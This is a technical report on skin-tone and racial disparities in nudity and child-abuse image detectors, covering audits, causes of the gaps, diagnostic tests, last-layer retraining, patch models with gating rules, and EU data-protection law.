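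Another limit is that the card uses American racial categories, which, as Rodriguez and colleagues point out, don't measure physical traits. If half of the images tagged as Black showed people with medium skin and had a recall of 80%, recall for the darker half would be about 43%. The gap may also be due mostly to something other than skin tone that is associated with the racial tag.

OpenAI's result weakens the assumption that a detector with good overall recall works about equally well for everyone. The classifier came from a large company with expert help and access to real case data, and a big gap between groups remained. A vendor that has never measured its nudity detector's recall by group has no grounds for saying its detector does better.

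A vendor can't use the lower false positive rates (FPRs) that Leu and colleagues found for darker skin to show that its detector works well for darker-skinned people, because a detector that gives lower scores to one group will produce fewer false alarms and more misses for that group. Suppose a nudity detector has an FPR of 5% and a recall of 90% for lighter-skinned people, and that safe and nude images both have bell-shaped score distributions of equal width. If every score for darker-skinned people is half a standard deviation lower, their FPR falls to 1.6% and their recall to 78%.

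The audit and the model card would both fit that pattern, although they concern different models, tasks and labels. Lower false positive rates could also come from differences in the safe photographs, in which case they would not be evidence about recall. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor needs both error rates for the same detector and the same groups. If the detector gives lower scores to all of the affected group's images, a lower threshold for that group would bring both rates close to those of other groups, but no threshold would do so if the detector is worse at telling the group's nude images from its safe ones.

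### Responses and the state of reporting

Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Camille François, Margaret Mitchell and Juliet Shen, praise OpenAI for disclosing the disparity but say it should also investigate the causes and demonstrate improvement. They argue that publishing a gap lets safety teams adjust their thresholds and human review, and that hiding it does not protect any child. They cite research on other kinds of image recognition in which greater transparency led to less racial bias.

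Not all of the praise comes from outsiders. François is the founding president of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to its own software. But she and several of the others had called for model cards months before this one appeared, and they don't play down the result.

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that other child safety classifiers probably have similar biases. The image-filtering research they cite, Leu and colleagues' audit of false alarms, supports the general point that image filters can treat groups differently, but not the specific expectation that other classifiers miss more images of Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues also expect classifiers trained on other data, such as the UK's Child Abuse Imagery Database, to perform differently, so the size of OpenAI's gap is a poor guide to the size of anyone else's.

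According to Rodriguez and colleagues, other developers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so we can't tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than theirs. Public evidence on nudity detectors is also limited. Neither Leu and colleagues' audit nor Zawadzka and Głomb's newer comparison gives recall by skin tone.

François and colleagues propose closed evaluation servers to get comparable figures. A trusted body such as NCMEC or the Internet Watch Foundation would keep a set of verified images, run the models that developers submit, and return the results by demographic group, so the developers would never handle the images. OpenAI has also called for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun a study, led by the researcher Rebecca Portnoff, of how accurate CSAM detection tools are.

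For nudity detectors, the data trust that McDonald and colleagues proposed could serve the same purpose with images from consenting adults. Detecting a gap as large as OpenAI's, between a recall of 61.3% and one of 84.5%, would take only about 58 nude images per group, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two rates.

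## Finding the cause of a disparity

If an audit finds that a detector misses more nude images of darker-skinned people than of lighter-skinned people, there are several possible causes. The training data may have too few pictures of darker-skinned people. The detector may have learned to use skin tone as a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason for it. Cameras may expose dark skin badly, annotators may have labelled the group's pictures by a different standard, or the operator may have set the threshold to suit the majority. These causes need different repairs, and several can contribute to the same disparity.

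Error rates alone can't distinguish between the possible causes of a disparity. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, point out that one can always construct opposing causal explanations that fit the same dataset equally well. An auditor has to change something, such as the threshold, the exposure or the training data, and see whether the gap changes with it.

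### A threshold set on the majority

The threshold is the easiest thing to check, because the auditor needs only scores and correct labels. If nine tenths of the images an operator used to choose a threshold show lighter-skinned people, the threshold will suit that group. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) argues that we should expect a single threshold to work unequally across groups that differ in make-up and in how common the condition is. The paper is about medical models, but the point applies to any score with a cut-off.

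To check, the auditor draws a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen nude image scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so an AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The table compares two ways a detector could fail a darker-skinned group. The numbers are invented, and the scores are assumed to follow bell curves of equal width.

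| Group | AUC | FPR | Recall | FPR once the group has its own threshold with 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 0.98 | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Darker skin, every score half a standard deviation lower | 0.98 | 1.6% | 78% | 5% |
| Darker skin, nude and safe scores closer together | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 24% |

Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the curve unchanged. If the scores of nude and safe images lie closer together, the curve is worse, and raising recall to 90% means wrongly flagging almost a quarter of the group's safe images.

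An evaluator should first match the groups' images for difficulty, because any detector has a lower ROC curve on harder images. It also helps to compare the curves themselves and not only their areas, since two curves with the same AUC can differ at the low false positive rates most operators use.

Identical curves show that a change of threshold would close the gap, but they don't explain why one group's scores are lower.

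### A shortcut between skin tone and nudity

A shortcut can shift a whole group's scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the nude training images and 5% of the safe ones show darker skin. Darker skin is then evidence of nudity in that dataset, and a network that learns to predict the labels has a reason to use it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds of nudity given skin tone = odds from the rest of the image × P(skin tone | nude) / P(skin tone | safe).

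Suppose an image would score 0.30 on everything except skin tone, which gives odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. For darker skin the multiplier is 0.30/0.05 = 6, which raises the odds to 2.57 and the score to 0.72. For lighter skin it is 0.70/0.95 = 0.74, which lowers the odds to 0.32 and the score to 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the image only if the person has darker skin. The calculation assumes that skin tone is unrelated to everything else in the image, both among nude images and among safe ones.

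The next table adds a nude image and then reverses the proportions in the training data.

| Darker skin in the training data | Image | Score without skin tone | Score with darker skin | Score with lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of nude, 5% of safe | Safe | 0.30 | 0.72 (false alarm) | 0.24 |
| 30% of nude, 5% of safe | Nude | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.47 (missed) |
| 5% of nude, 30% of safe | Safe | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.53 (false alarm) |
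| 5% of nude, 30% of safe | Nude | 0.70 | 0.28 (missed) | 0.76 |

One mechanism can produce false alarms in one group and misses in another, and two detectors trained on different data can err in opposite directions.

Training data can easily become unbalanced. In *Leveraging Large-Scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models*, Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2022) explain that explicit images are plentiful on the web, while a varied set of safe images is hard to collect. Because the explicit and safe images come from different sources, they can differ in skin tone without anyone intending it.

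This could reconcile the published findings on false alarms. In Raji's account of Clarifai, the pornography was more diverse than the stock photographs, as in the top half of the table. The detectors that Leu and colleagues audited flagged lighter skin more often, as they would if their training data had the opposite pattern. Some collections of nude images may lean towards lighter skin. *When Image Generation Goes Wrong* reports that when Stable Diffusion models were asked for nude and sexual images without mention of race, software classified 41.1% of the people as White and 7.9% as Black. Black people made up 12.4% across all the study's prompts, which also covered violence. The paper attributes the pattern to the generators' training data, which included LAION-5B. LAION drew the examples for its nudity classifier from the same collection.

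But this is only a possible reconciliation. A generator's output is indirect evidence about its training images, and Leu and colleagues note that LAION didn't explain how it chose the classifier's training examples. The share of darker-skinned people among the safe examples is also unknown, and the argument depends on the ratio between the two shares.

The Stable Diffusion checker fits the explanation worst. Its skin tone gap was the one that gender explained least, but nobody trained the checker on nude and safe examples, so any association with skin tone would have to come from CLIP's training or from the checker's list of concepts.

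A builder can start by counting how often the feature behind a suspected shortcut appears in random samples of 200 nude and 200 safe training images. If it appeared in 30% of the nude images and 5% of the safe ones, the gap would be 25 points, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 32. That would show that the shortcut was available in the training data, but not that the detector uses it.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed a direct test of whether a model uses a patient attribute as a shortcut. They trained networks to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and gave each network a second output that predicted the patient's age. They rewarded or penalised the age prediction to different degrees, which produced 125 models that differed in how strongly they encoded age. If age is a shortcut, models that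 encode it more strongly should also be less fair across age groups.

The correlation between encoding and unfairness was 0.22 on the original data. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers removed images so that patients with fluid were about 11 years older on average than those without. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was not significant.

The test can also clear a suspect. In a model for skin conditions, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. That looks like a shortcut, but changing how strongly the network encoded age had no significant effect on the unfairness. (The p-value was 0.07, so a weak effect remains possible.)

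For a nudity detector, the second output would predict skin tone. Only someone who can retrain the detector many times can use this method. An outside auditor can instead recolour the skin in test images, which shows whether skin tone affects the score but not where the effect came from.

After recolouring had mostly ruled out skin tone as the cause of IBM's errors on dark-skinned women, Muthukumar and colleagues noticed that 29 of the 33 women it had misclassified had short hair. The classifier was right for 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair and 75% of those with short hair. But when they trained other classifiers on faces cropped to leave out the hair, the gap between lighter- and darker-skinned women remained. Hair was therefore not needed to produce a gap, though it could still have affected IBM's classifier, which this experiment did not test.

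### Too few images of a group

Scarcity is a different problem from a shortcut. Suppose a training set has 10,000 nude and 10,000 safe images, and 500 of each show darker skin. Skin tone then doesn't predict the label, but the network has few examples from which to learn what nudity looks like on darker skin. If the builder adds 2,000 nude images of darker-skinned people and no safe ones, darker-skinned people will appear in 21% of the nude images and 5% of the safe ones. The network will have more examples to learn from, but it can now use darker skin as a shortcut for predicting nudity.

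Shortcuts and shortages also usually produce different errors. A simple shortcut moves a group's scores in one direction, so one error rate rises while the other falls. A shortage tends to bring nude and safe scores closer together, which lowers the ROC curve and can raise both rates. This difference suggests the cause but doesn't prove it, since bad exposure can have the same effect.

Developers can test whether a disparity comes from having too few training images of a group by training copies of the detector with, say, 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 images of the group in each class, while keeping everything else fixed. If the group's errors on new images are still falling at 1,000, more images would probably help. If the errors stopped falling at 250, the disparity has another cause. Each size needs several training runs, because results vary from run to run.

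A small number of training images from a group is, by itself, weak evidence that the shortage caused the disparity. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) cites research on face recognition in which balancing the number of people or images from each group did not make accuracy equal across groups.

### Camera and exposure

Poor exposure can remove detail that a detector needs before the detector processes the photograph. In a collection of ID-style photographs, *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) found that photographs of African Americans were more often underexposed and those of Caucasians more often overexposed.

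Pangelinan and colleagues measured how much of a gap between two groups lighting could explain. They used police photographs of Black and white women and a face recognition system that scored how similar two pictures of the same woman were. White women's scores were lower on average. The researchers then matched Black and white women's pairs of photographs by how much the brightness changed within each pair. In the 1,000 best-matched sets, where brightness hardly changed, the gap between the groups shrank by 46.8%. Choosing photographs by how brightness was spread over the face shrank it by as much as 57.6%. Average scores rose for both groups.

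This is good evidence that lighting matters, though the chosen photographs may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also shows that bad exposure affects light skin as well as dark. Many of the white women's pictures had large areas of nearly white pixels where facial detail had disappeared.

An auditor can compare the groups separately in good and dim light. Suppose recall is 92% in good light and 70% in dim light for both groups, but 40% of the darker-skinned group's images are dim and only 10% of the lighter-skinned group's. Overall recall is 83% for the darker-skinned group and 90% for the lighter-skinned group, and the gap disappears once the auditor separates the images by lighting. If a gap remains among the well-lit images, lighting isn't the whole cause.

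The auditor should judge exposure from the background or a grey card in the picture rather than from the skin, because matching the groups on skin brightness would remove the difference the audit is meant to measure.

A stricter test uses several exposures of the same scene. If a longer exposure raises recall for darker-skinned people to the level for lighter-skinned people, the original exposure was responsible for the disparity. Brightening a finished picture is a weaker test, because it can't recover detail in shadows that the camera recorded as pure black.

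### Biased labels

*No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on medical imaging, uses the term "annotation disparity" for cases where people in different groups are labeled by different criteria. It warns that labels generated by software can introduce such a disparity if their quality varies between groups. In nudity datasets, an annotator may label a bikini explicit on one body and harmless on another. A detector trained on labels from software can also inherit that software's errors, as the NudeNet classifier may have done from Yahoo's model.

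Sarridis and colleagues label safe images automatically. They run a first detector over 99.2 million Flickr pictures and add the high-scoring ones to the training data as safe, reasoning that nearly all are false alarms. If the first detector wrongly flags many darker-skinned people, adding those pictures as safe examples should weaken the shortcut. But any real nudes among the high-scoring pictures are also labeled safe, and if one group appears in more of them, the method creates a label bias. The method improved accuracy by 1.32% on a standard pornography test, but that result doesn't show its effect on any one group.

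Jones and Glocker tested what biased labels do to a network. In medical image datasets, they relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested them all on correct labels. The damage depended on how easily a network could tell the groups apart. The reason is visible if one writes the prediction for an image x as a weighted average over groups a:

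P(positive | x) = Σₐ P(positive | x, a) × P(a | x).

If the image reveals the person's group, the network can learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group. Otherwise, the correctly labelled group's images mostly outweigh the errors.

Across eleven combinations of dataset and group, the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy where a classifier could identify the group with an AUC below 0.9. Above that level, accuracy on the mislabelled group tended to fall further the easier its members were to identify. In close-up pictures of skin conditions, a classifier could tell lighter from darker skin types with an AUC of 0.89, just below that level. Pictures of whole bodies probably reveal skin tone at least as well, so a nudity detector could well learn a labelling bias against one group.

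An audit can overlook this if the test labels have the same bias, because nude images labelled "safe" drop out of the recall calculation.

To test whether biased labels contribute to a disparity, an auditor can have annotators relabel a random sample of images from each group, using a written definition and without seeing the original labels. The auditor then compares how many labels change, and in which direction. Because the new annotators may share the original annotators' bias, the auditor can also show some annotators a version of a picture with lighter skin and others a version with darker skin, with the permission of the people shown, and check whether the labels differ.

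### Testing for a representation problem

Several of these causes can make a detector's scores worse at separating nude from non-nude images for one group. The fault may then lie in the features or in the last layer, which weighs them. People often say that a model "represents a group poorly" without saying how to check this.

A testable definition is this: a detector has a representation problem for a group if its frozen features separate the group's nude images from its safe ones less well than they do for other groups. "Frozen" means that nobody changes the layers that compute the features. The auditor can measure the separation with a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each number in the representation a weight and adds up the results:

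1. Run matched nude and safe images from each group through the network and save the representations.
2. For each group, train a probe on the same number of images, half of them nude.
3. Test each probe on new images from its own group, and compare the AUCs with intervals.
4. Repeat with different random selections, since a probe with hundreds of weights can fit a small sample by luck.

Suppose the detector's own scores have an AUC of 0.98 for lighter skin and 0.92 for darker skin. If the probes reach 0.98 for both groups, the features contain the information and the last layer uses it badly. If the darker group's probe also reaches only 0.92, the problem is more likely in the features.

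If a linear probe gives a low result, the auditor should try a small nonlinear classifier, which may find information that the linear probe can't. The auditor should also check whether people can classify the same images, because the photographs may lack the necessary detail. If people can classify them easily and no probe can, the network has lost information that was in the photographs.

An outsider can do all this for detectors built on CLIP without the vendor's help, because the CLIP network is public. Two of the three detectors in Leu and colleagues' audit use the same version of CLIP, so one set of embeddings would work for both.

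Successfully training a probe to predict skin tone from a network's internal representations does not prove that the network is biased, because a network can contain information about a group without using it in its decisions. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally well. Those trained on balanced data had an average disparity of 1.6% per decade of age, compared with 47% for those trained on skewed data.

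### Retraining only the last layer

If a network's features are good, replacing its last layer should be enough to fix the disparity. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this approach in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using image sets with known shortcuts. They kept the trained network's features and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every combination of label and shortcut. For a nudity detector, this would mean equal numbers of nude and safe images at each skin tone. The multiplier in Bayes' rule would then be 1, so skin tone would not help predict the label in that set.

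One of their datasets shows waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of each on the matching background. The other shows celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair, with blond men making up 1% of the data. These are the accuracies before and after:

| Task | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond or not | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |

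The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, and the shortcut usually gave the right answer on that data.

Even a network that had only seen birds on matching backgrounds learned features of the birds themselves. It got 38.4% of the worst group right, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The method had trouble mainly when the shortcut was perfect and the real feature was much harder to learn, as when a simple handwritten digit always indicated whether the picture below it showed a car or a truck.

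Last-layer retraining can raise accuracy on one group of images while lowering it on another. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the harmless lesions in their data had a coloured patch stuck on the skin beside them, and none of the cancers did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%. The equivalent in a nudity detector would be catching many more nude images while the false positive rate rose from about 6% to 22%.

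Le and colleagues also found features that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. The new last layer kept some of these features. It can change a feature's weight, but it can't separate the feature's response to lesions from its response to patches. The researchers identified these features with a kind of heat map, which they acknowledge may be inaccurate.

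In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) studied why the method sometimes seemed to work even without balanced data. They varied the size of the minority groups in the original training set and in the set used to retrain the last layer. Retraining helped the worst-performing group substantially only when the second set was better balanced than the first. An operator therefore can't expect much from retraining on another sample of the same skewed collection. The balanced set has to include nude images of darker-skinned people, which are the hardest to obtain with consent.

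None of these experiments involved nudity, so they justify testing last-layer retraining but don't show that it would repair a nudity detector. If retraining closes the gap in both error rates, the original last layer caused the disparity. If retraining fails but a probe trained only on the affected group does well, the features are adequate but one set of weights doesn't suit both groups. If both fail, the features probably need to change.

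### What heat maps can show

Leu and colleagues used two methods to make the heat maps in their audit. For the convolutional network they used Grad-CAM, which weights each of the network's late feature maps by how strongly the score depends on it and then adds the maps together. For the two CLIP-based detectors they used RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes.

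Besides faces and hands, the maps often highlighted people eating. In those pictures, the convolutional network's maps covered the mouth and face, while the Stable Diffusion checker's covered the food. Leu and colleagues call the reasons unclear. The convolutional network may associate open mouths with sex or react to close-ups, which are common in such pictures.

The maps can't distinguish between these explanations because they show where the network responded but not why. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) illustrates this with birds, where heat maps for different species all tend to highlight the head or upper body, whether the network relied on colour, texture or shape. A map centred on a woman's face is equally compatible with a response to skin tone, make-up, expression or the size of the face in the frame. Skin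 tone is especially hard to identify this way because it isn't confined to one part of the body.

The maps themselves may also be unreliable. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods produce nearly the same map for different answers, so a map for "porn" might look much like the map for "neutral" on the same photograph. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), two networks found defects with the same accuracy, about 90%, but their Grad-CAM maps rarely highlighted the same quarter of the image.

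Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in X-rays and pictures of dogs. Heat maps could confirm a visible shortcut, such as a hospital tag, if the tester already suspected it. They worked less well when the shortcut was a blurred background, and sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model didn't use. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanations helped people who didn't know what to look for. The heat maps came from methods other than Grad-CAM and RISE, so the results may not apply to those two.

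*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a more favourable result for Grad-CAM. The Grad-CAM map peaked on a planted marker in every marked image. In 92% of the images without a marker, it also peaked on the empty spot where the marker would have been. The book counts this in Grad-CAM's favour, because the map exposes the shortcut even when the marker is absent. But someone who didn't know about the marker would only see a map highlighting an empty spot.

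Auditors can still use heat maps to choose experiments. To test whether the detector reacts to eating or to close-ups, an auditor can make two copies of each flagged picture, one with the mouth and food covered and one set in a wider frame so that the face is smaller. If only the covered copies score lower than the originals, the detector probably reacts to eating. If only the wider copies do, it probably reacts to close-ups.

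## Building a patch model and attaching it to a detector

A patch model is worth considering when a detector is bad at separating one group's nude images from its safe ones and the operator can't retrain it. If the group's scores are only shifted, changing the threshold takes less work. If a photograph is too dark even for people to classify, a second model won't help. To build and attach a patch, the operator collects the detector's errors, trains the patch, chooses a gate and a combining rule, sets the thresholds and monitors the system in use.

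### Collecting the errors

False alarms are easier to collect than misses, because people appeal when a platform removes a harmless picture and moderators see whatever the detector flags. To find misses, the builder can run a detector of a different design over the unflagged images and have people check the ones it flags, but this finds only misses that the second detector catches. A labelled set of nude images, held with consent, avoids that bias. If the base detector's recall for the group is 60%, a set of 5,000 nude images of people in that group will yield 2,000 misses.

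The patch also needs safe training images that resemble the nude images the detector missed. If the missed images mostly come from dim bedrooms and the safe ones from sunny streets, the patch can learn to flag dim light instead of nudity. It can also learn to rely on skin tone, even when trained on a single group, because the group's darkest tones may be more common in the nude images than in the safe ones.

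The builder has to hold out some of the detector's errors for testing, and no person can appear in both the training and test sets. The test needs about 96 misses to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share that the patch catches. If the detector's recall is 60%, the builder has to set aside about 240 nude images to get that many misses.

### Training the patch

If a probe trained on the group does well on the base detector's features, the patch can be a new last layer that uses the same features. If the probe does badly, or the vendor supplies only scores, the patch needs a network of its own.

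A separate network may need a lot of training data. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a model that classifies text by reading a written policy, and notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform it. Few builders could collect that many nude images of one group with consent.

A patch doesn't have to learn from nude images, though. Kim, Kim and Nam (2024), in *A Framework for Portrait Stylization with Skin-Tone Awareness and Nudity Identification*, built a filter for a service that redraws people's photographs in the style of Naver's web comics. They took two existing detectors based on CLIP and added BLIP, a model that describes pictures in words. Software then searches BLIP's caption for any of more than 100 words such as "naked". The team chose the words partly by studying images that existing filters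 had misjudged. These are the results on 12,252 photographs of people:

| Filter | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Caption keywords alone | 58.2% | 0.6% |
| LAION classifier | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| LAION classifier with keywords | 99.3% | 3.6% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 75.8% | 25.1% |
| Stable Diffusion checker with keywords | 87.1% | 25.3% |

The paper doesn't report false positive rates. The rates in this report come from two columns that the paper labels as F1 scores. Those columns match its accuracy and precision figures only if they show the share of each class that the filter classified correctly.

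The keywords caught only 58% of the nude images on their own, but they caught about half of the images that each detector missed. Kim and colleagues don't state how they combine the keyword and detector results, though the figures fit a rule that flags an image if either method does. If the images that guided the choice of words were also in the test, the gains are overstated. They also don't report the filter's recall by skin tone, although the other half of their paper is about preserving people's skin tone in the drawings.

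A patch's overall recall is a poor measure of its value. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the prompt filter caught 529 of the 685 images that broke the rules, but the image filter also caught 469 of those. The other 60 were 69% of the 87 images that the image filter missed. With the image generator in "thinking" mode, the prompt filter caught 49 of the 107 images that the image filter missed, or 46%. A builder comparing candidate patches should therefore count how many of the base detector's misses each one catches and how many safe images it newly flags.

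### Choosing the gate

The obvious gate estimates skin tone and activates the patch model for darker skin. It needs to find the skin first, and many methods start from the face. KDnuggets' *Improving Nudity Detection and NSFW Image Recognition* (2016) describes a nudity detector that took the range of skin tones from each person's face and nose, then looked for matching skin elsewhere. It could handle several people in one picture, but it found no nudity when no face was visible, and its overall accuracy was about 60%. A gate that reads skin tone from faces would likewise fail to activate the patch model for a photograph showing only a torso.

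The gate can also depend on the condition that causes the errors. If the detector fails mainly on dark skin in dim light, the gate can open for every photograph with a dim background. The builder then has to train the patch on all skin tones, but no software has to classify the person.

The gate can also use the base detector's own result. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial filter whose second stage runs only if the first stage flags an image or finds it ambiguous, or if the image contains text. This saves computing time and needs no information about skin tone. But an image without text never reaches the second stage if the first stage confidently gives it a low score. If most of a detector's misses in the affected group have very low scores, this kind of gate will send few of them to the patch model.

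### Combining the two models

Suppose the base detector has a recall of 60% and an FPR of 1% for a group. The patch catches half of the nude images that the base detector misses and wrongly flags another 2% of the safe ones. The gate passes 80% of the group's images, both nude and safe. If the system flags an image whenever either model does, then

recall = 60% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 40% = 76%, and

FPR = 1% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.6%.

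If one image in 100 is nude, 10,000 of the group's images include 100 nude and 9,900 safe ones. The base detector alone catches 60 of the nude images and wrongly flags 99 safe ones, a precision of 38%. The patched system catches 76 and wrongly flags 257, a precision of 23%. The patch finds 16 more nude images but adds 158 false alarms, so only about one in eleven of the added flags is right. In a collection where one image in five is nude, precision would fall only from 94% to 88%.

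Ten false alarms for every extra nude image caught may be acceptable for a phone warning that people can dismiss, but probably not for automatic removal of posts.

A rule that flags an image when either model does can reduce misses but not false alarms, because everything the base detector flags stays flagged. It therefore cannot fix the extra false alarms that Leu and colleagues found for lighter skin. Requiring both models to flag an image can reduce false alarms but not misses.

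Sending the image to the patch alone can reduce both missed nude images and false alarms if the patch makes fewer of each error, but the system then misses any nude images that only the base detector would have caught. If the patch catches 90% of the nude images that the base detector catches and repeats half of the base detector's false alarms, the patch alone has a recall of 74% and an FPR of 2.5% on the images that pass the gate.

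A learned correction keeps the base score and adjusts it. The adjustment usually works on log-odds, so that the result stays between 0 and 1:

log(s/(1 − s)) = log(b/(1 − b)) + g(x) · c(x),

where b is the base score, s the final score, g(x) the gate and c(x) the correction, which the builder trains while keeping the base detector fixed. With the gate open, a correction of +1 raises a missed nude image from 0.35 to 0.59, and a correction of −1 lowers a safe one from 0.60 to 0.36. The correction can therefore lower both errors, but it has to learn which images need which adjustment, and with few examples it may fit their accidental features.

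If the correction is the same for the whole group, it amounts to a separate threshold for that group. With c = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the group's images whenever the base score is above 0.27. A separate threshold needs no patch model, but it still needs a gate to decide which threshold applies, and it can only trade false positives for false negatives or the reverse.

The table compares the rules when 80% of the group's images pass the gate and one image in 100 is nude. The threshold row assumes bell-shaped score distributions of equal width.

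| Rule for images that pass the gate | Error it can lower | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector alone | None | 60% | 1.0% | 38% |
| Flag if either model flags | Misses | 76% | 2.6% | 23% |
| Flag if both models flag | False alarms | 55% | 0.6% | 48% |
| Patch only | Both, if the patch is better at both | 71% | 2.2% | 25% |
| Learned correction | Both | Depends on the correction | Depends on the correction | Depends on the correction |
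| Separate threshold | One, by raising the other | 73% | 2.6% | 22% |

The separate threshold gains almost 13 of the 16 points of recall that the "either" rule gains, at the same FPR. The patch is still better, but by much less than it seems when compared only with the unchanged detector. Builders can't tell whether the patch is worth training until they have tried a separate threshold.

### When the gate is wrong

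The recall of 76% holds only if the gate is as likely to pass nude images that the base detector misses as those it catches. If the gate passes all the nude images that the base detector catches and only half of those the detector misses, the gate still passes 80% of the group's nude images, but recall is 60% + 0.5 × 0.5 × 40% = 70%. The builder should therefore measure how many of the base detector's misses pass the gate.

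Lighting can make a gate open or stay shut by mistake. In a dim room, a gate that measures the lightness of skin pixels also opens for lighter-skinned people. A strong flash can make dark skin look lighter and keep the gate shut. A gate that first has to detect a face may do nothing if the picture is too dark for it to find one.

A small change in exposure can shift a person's individual typology angle by more than 20°, so two photographs of someone with a borderline skin tone, taken minutes apart, could fall on opposite sides of the gate's cut-off. A gradual gate makes the change less abrupt, but a small difference in the gate value can still change the decision. With a base score of 0.35, a patch score of 0.80 and a decision threshold of 0.5, a gate value of 0.3 gives a weighted average of 0.485, just below the threshold, while a value of 0.4 gives 0.53, just above it. The builder can also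 set the cut-off well inside the range of medium skin and train the patch on medium tones too, so that uncertain cases go to a model trained on similar skin.

The gate opens more often for pictures of several people. If it opens whenever it places anyone in the group, and it wrongly places 5% of lighter-skinned people there, it will open for 19% of pictures of four lighter-skinned people (assuming independent errors). The patch then scores everyone in the picture. Cropping each person and scoring the crops separately avoids this, but the patch then has to be trained on crops, and bodies that touch or overlap are hard to separate.

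Lighter-skinned people whose images reach the patch by mistake can outnumber the people it was meant for. Even when they don't, they can receive more of its new false alarms. Suppose the group supplies 1,000 of every 10,000 images, and the gate passes 80% of the group's images and 5% of everyone else's. The patch then receives 800 images from the group and 450 from outside it. If it newly flags 6% of the safe images it receives from outside the group, because it never trained on such people, it adds about 27 false alarms for them and 16 for the group. The FPR for people outside the group rises by only 0.3 points, which could be easy to miss in a table of error rates. To prevent these false alarms, the builder can run the gate over a varied collection and train the patch on whatever passes, including the gate's mistakes.

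### Setting thresholds and monitoring

The builder should set the patch's threshold on held-out images that have gone through the whole system, including the gate. The builder can decide how many added false alarms are acceptable and use the lowest patch threshold that stays within that number. The operator can also treat the patch's flags differently from the original detector's. François and colleagues suggest sending images to human reviewers where a team knows its classifier is weak. In the worked example, moderators would review 174 added flags and confirm 16.

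Once the system is running, the operator should record how often the gate opens, how many flags come from the patch alone, and how many of those a person overturns. A sudden change in how often the gate opens may come from new camera software rather than new users. An update to the base detector is a bigger problem, because if the new version catches the same images as the patch, the patch adds only false alarms. The operator also needs new labelled images to find what both models miss, since these records don't include it.

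Small tests can make an update look better than it is. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of prompts for sexual content that led to a forbidden image reaching the user fell from 2.07% to 0.52% with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of two new models. These percentages fit a drop from four such images to one in a test of 193 prompts, and OpenAI reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

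### Whether the gate may infer skin tone

A gate that estimates skin tone sorts people by a trait closely associated with race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including data that reveal racial or ethnic origin. Skin tone is not on the list, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held, in case C-184/20, that the restrictions also cover data that reveal a listed trait indirectly. An operator could argue that a lightness reading doesn't reveal anyone's origin, especially if the software discards it at once, but a regulator could reply that the operator uses the reading because it separates groups of people.

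The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, widening an exception that allows the use of special-category data to correct bias. The new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets providers of high-risk systems use this data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The earlier rule covered only those providers. Digital Policy Alert (2026) reports that the amendment adds deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the extension more broadly, as covering AI models and systems. A nudity detector is not obviously high-risk, so its operator would have to check whether the article's conditions cover it.

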